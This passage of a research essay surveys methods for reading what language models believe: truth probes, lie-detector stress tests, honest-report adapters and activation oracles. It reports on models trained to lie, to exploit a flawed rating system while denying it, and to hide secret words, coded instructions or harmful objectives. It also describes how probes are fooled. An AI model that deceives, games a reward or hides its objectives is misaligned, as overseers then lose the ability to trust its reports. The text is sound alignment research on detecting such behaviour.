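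The result is harder to interpret because the misaligned models also defended harmless errors of geography at high rates, even though the probe scores for those errors had barely changed. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the challenge partly measures a general unwillingness to back down. It also measures something else, since Llama defended false claims more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%). But if a model defends the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany while the probe still scores it as false, the two tests give conflicting results about what the model believes.

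Open Character Training had an intermediate effect on the probe. In Llama, it moved the persona's false beliefs 0.20 further toward the true end of the scale than it moved the matching falsehoods. Persona fine-tuning produced no such difference. The model trained this way also denied modern facts unknown to the persona about 37 percentage points more often than the original model did. Thorough enough character training can therefore start to change what the model represents as true.

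A direct query would be of limited use. When a role comes from a prompt, the model's own estimate seems to remain, but developers can usually get it by deleting the prompt and asking the Assistant. They would need a direct query most when training has built the character into the model, because then there is no prompt to delete. But the same training may also have changed the estimate.

### When the reading follows the role

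Even without training, a conversation can change a probe's readings more than the Darwin experiments suggest. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, reading the activations at the word "yes" or "no". They then told Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was opposite day and showed it two examples. The probe then scored wrong answers as factual and right answers as non-factual.

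The probe might have learned to detect the answer that the situation calls for, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a better one on examples from both normal days and opposite days. Its readings still flipped during a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness, and during another in which an AI teaches the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. They flipped only for questions on the topic of the conversation and stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth as the model took each side.

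Nobody can be sure of the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?", so a flip on that question is hard to interpret. In the chakra conversation, which is a clearer case, the model's own answers to questions on the topic went from 78% correct to 0%, and the probe readings flipped with them. But Lampinen and colleagues tried only a few conversations, and they attribute the changes to role-play and do not conclude that the model's knowledge changed.

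It isn't clear why the Darwin experiments found so little movement and those by Lampinen and colleagues found so much. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations at the end of a complete statement in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read them at the assistant's one-word answer, where the answer expected in the conversation may matter more. That can't be the full explanation, because the Darwin results changed little when Sturgeon and colleagues moved the statements into the assistant's turn. Perhaps it matters that the Darwin prompt openly assigned a role, whereas in the chakra conversation the Assistant itself was drawn into making strange claims. Lampinen and colleagues found much weaker changes after the model had written a clearly fictional science-fiction story, which supports this idea.

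A developer using a probe for direct queries could reduce the problem by scoring each question in a fresh context. She would then learn what the model represents at the start of a conversation, which may not be what it relies on fifty messages later.

### A truthful persona learned from text

An older account explains why a probe's readings might depend on characters. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) asked how a model could learn to separate truth from falsehood when nobody labels its training text. They proposed that reliable sources resemble one another. The BBC and the *New York Times* agree on many facts and write in a similar style, so a model can group them under a truthful persona. When a new text seems to come from this group, the model continues it as those sources would.

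Joshi and colleagues tested this on the early chatbot Alpaca with the TruthfulQA questions. A probe given only the activations for the question could predict, better than chance, whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The model had not yet produced an answer, so the probe must have relied on something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it. They take the probe's success as a sign that the model was already inferring what sort of speaker would reply.

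They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, and training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't help. The model can't have learned the new answers from the training examples, so it had probably learned which kind of speaker to imitate. Learning to say "no" more may also have contributed, because "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA.

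Joshi and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on equations by invented authors, so that they could control the training text. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, a symbol might truly mean addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, while some authors used it for subtraction and wrote 1. In one version, some authors were nearly always right about every operator and others were nearly always wrong. In a second version, each author was right about some operators and wrong about others. The researchers then tested the models on new authors whose equations covered only three of the four operators. In the first version, when a new author was right about those three, the model also gave true answers for the fourth. In the second version, the model gave false answers for the same author, because the most similar author in the training text was wrong about the fourth operator.

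In a further test, probes could recover both the true result and the false one from the model's activations before it wrote its answer, whichever author it was imitating. The model seemed to compute both and then choose the one that suited the author. So in this toy case, both answers were present beneath the character, whether or not it was truthful, and one of them was "the truth" for the model because of its link to a group of authors.

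Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept. If their account is right, a truth probe may detect "the sort of thing reliable sources say", and a query aimed beneath one character would reach another, better-informed one. That would be enough to find out what happens when you break a mirror, but not to identify the drug whose danger no chemist has noticed. Joshi and colleagues say that, on their hypothesis, a model couldn't generalize to contexts where its training data contain no truthful statements.

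The Darwin experiments don't refute this account. A model that plays Darwin while separately representing what reliable modern sources say about the aether could give the same probe readings as a model that represents the physics itself. Joshi and colleagues present their hypothesis as only one possible explanation, and they worked with models that are small and old by 2026 standards.

### What else a probe might be reading

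Philosophers made a more general objection early on. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that two early probing methods failed to generalize in very basic ways. They argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs. In a post about the work, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they also reject recent arguments that language models have no beliefs, saying these rest on a philosophical mistake.

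A probe that correctly labels statements as true or false may be detecting something other than truth. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also more likely to occur in text than "Paris is the capital of Germany", fits better with everything else people write about Paris, and is believed by nearly everybody. A probe that detects likelihood, coherence or common opinion will therefore get the same labels right as one that detects truth. To find out which property a probe has learned, researchers need statements that have some of these properties but not others.

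von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, constructed some. They had three models answer almost 1,500 questions each, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They then tried eight existing probes on the answers. They report the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is what guessing would achieve and a score near 0 means that the probe nearly always gets the order wrong.

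At first most probes did well, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a prompt that described a strange character, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues put both true and false answers after the character's prompt, several probes did worse than guessing.

They then made three more sets of questions, each designed to separate truth from one other property:

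- For likelihood, they put wrong answers in the prompt along with a scoring rule that rewards them, so that the next wrong answer became more probable than the right one.
- For the character's belief, the prompt said, for instance, that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13 but might not say so.
- For compliance, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offered the right answer in round ones, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the correct format, "[11]".

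The table gives the scores of three existing probes and a new one on Llama:

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
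| New training mixture | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the compliance test, all but one of the existing probes did worse than chance. They had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually coincides with telling the truth. The new probe's training examples include questions where the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, so its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues admit. Its success with the characters is more informative, because none of them appeared in its training examples.

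There are probably other confusing properties that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

These tests also don't rule out the truthful persona. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the helpful assistant consistently says, and they discarded every question the assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, the truth, expert opinion and the Assistant's usual answer are all the same. A probe that detected only what the Assistant would normally say could therefore get a perfect score, and on the persona selection view the Assistant is another character.

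To separate these readings, researchers need models whose Assistant denies something that the model relies on. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes 13 models that come close to this. They were trained to lie, and their written reasoning contains evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. We would expect this if the detectors had partly relied on the Assistant's default answer. But the training might instead have rotated the truth direction, as it did in the misaligned models, so that detectors made for other models no longer fit.

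The synthetic-document test suggested earlier for truth markers, which uses an invented fact that every expert denies, would also work for probes. A probe for the model's picture of the world should score the fact as true, while a probe for a truthful persona or common opinion should score it as false. Researchers could also push the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's conclusions in other tasks change accordingly. Lampinen and colleagues pushed activations this way and found that the same push could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

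### Training a separate honest report

Even a perfect truth probe would have gaps. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false, which a truth probe would not flag. A probe also scores only statements that someone has thought to write down, so to learn something unexpected, developers need the model to state it.

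In its 2025 work on confessions, summarized in *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained a model to add an honest report after its answer. The reward for an honest confession didn't depend on how well the model did the task, so a model that had cheated lost nothing by admitting it. According to that summary, the confessions rarely missed misbehavior. A reward like this requires a grader that can tell what the model did, so it gives the least guidance where graders can't check.

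Developers can also fine-tune for honesty in general. *Spilling the Beans* trained models to imitate admissions of mistakes on simple factual questions. Dietz and colleagues report that this training carried over to models with hidden harmful objectives, which then admitted those objectives. They also report a 2025 Anthropic finding that training a model to be more honest in ordinary chats can improve its reports about itself. The hidden objectives are a harder test than the simple questions, but researchers had chosen the objectives and so knew what a true confession would be.

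Dietz and colleagues keep the honest reporter separate from the model it reports on by putting the reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The adapter stays off while the model answers a user. It then comes on, and a short text in the model's own voice says that its personality has changed and that it should honestly review what it did. The reporter writes a review that ends with "pass" or "fail". Because the adapter is off during the answer, training the reporter can't make the original model's answers worse.

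The difficult part was finding training examples for which the right review was known. Dietz and colleagues gave a model the same task under two prompts, one neutral and one meant to bring out a particular fault. For flattery, the task might be to comment on a user's essay, and the second prompt might add that the user must not be upset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews that the reporter learned to imitate. Unlike an ordinary reviewer, it could see the responses to both prompts. Filtering left 28,321 examples on 11 topics.

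They tested the reporter on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit the invented preferences of a flawed rating system, such as a preference for country populations in parentheses, and to deny doing so. When asked to review its own answers, the model never admitted to exploiting the preferences. With the best reporter, it flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited them and cleared 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the invented preferences flagged only 46.1%, so the reporter must have used the trained model's internal knowledge. Some reviews also named the preference involved.

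The error rates are low, but they come from a test in which half the answers were bad. If only 100 of 10,000 answers were bad, the same reporter would flag about 97 of them along with about 465 good ones, so only 17% of the flagged answers would be bad. Dietz and colleagues also trained each version only once and reported the result from the best of several wordings of the request.

In the best versions, the network processed the whole conversation again with the adapter on, which slightly changed its weights, so the reporter didn't use the exact internal states that had produced the answer. When Dietz and colleagues applied the adapter only to the text after the answer, which preserved those states, overall accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%.

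The reporter combines the two proposals. It is an honest character, but unlike a mere description of an honest speaker, it shares the model's weights and learns from examples to report what the model knows. This is a better test of hidden knowledge than most because outsiders couldn't have found the invented preferences by reading the answers. But people had made up the preferences and could state each of them in a sentence, so the test didn't cover anything that the model had discovered and nobody knew.

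### Training a second model to read activations

Another approach leaves the original model's voice out entirely. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations. They take an activation vector $v$ from the model under study and add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder in the prompt, scaled to the same length:

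$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as "Is this statement true?"

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions that the other model had received, classifying texts, and predicting the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. The correct answers were in the original text or an existing dataset, so grading was easy. Training rewarded the oracle for matching these answers, and most of the examples had nothing to do with honesty.

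Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on secrets that researchers had trained into models. In one game, a model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activations. In another test, a model followed hidden coded instructions, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The secrets didn't appear in readable form in the text, but the researchers already knew them.

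An oracle can also give the correct answer without detecting what the model believes. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, a 2026 follow-up, points out that an oracle can often reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from the text alone. Suppose we take activations from a model that has just read the question about the broken mirror and ask the oracle whether the model believes in the bad luck. The oracle could reconstruct the question and say "no" because it knows that this is a superstition. It would give the same answer about a model that did believe in it. The follow-up proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers, but expects the largest gains to come from a better training task.

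Planted secrets avoid this problem when nothing in the text gives them away, but they can't show whether an oracle would report a discovery. Researchers could come closer to testing this by asking about things that nobody knows yet but somebody soon will, such as the result of an ongoing drug trial. They would record the answers of the oracle, the honest reporter and the Assistant before the result came in. If the oracle or the reporter was right more often than the Assistant, it would have drawn out knowledge that the Assistant didn't express. Such a test would still provide little evidence about harms that no trial measures.
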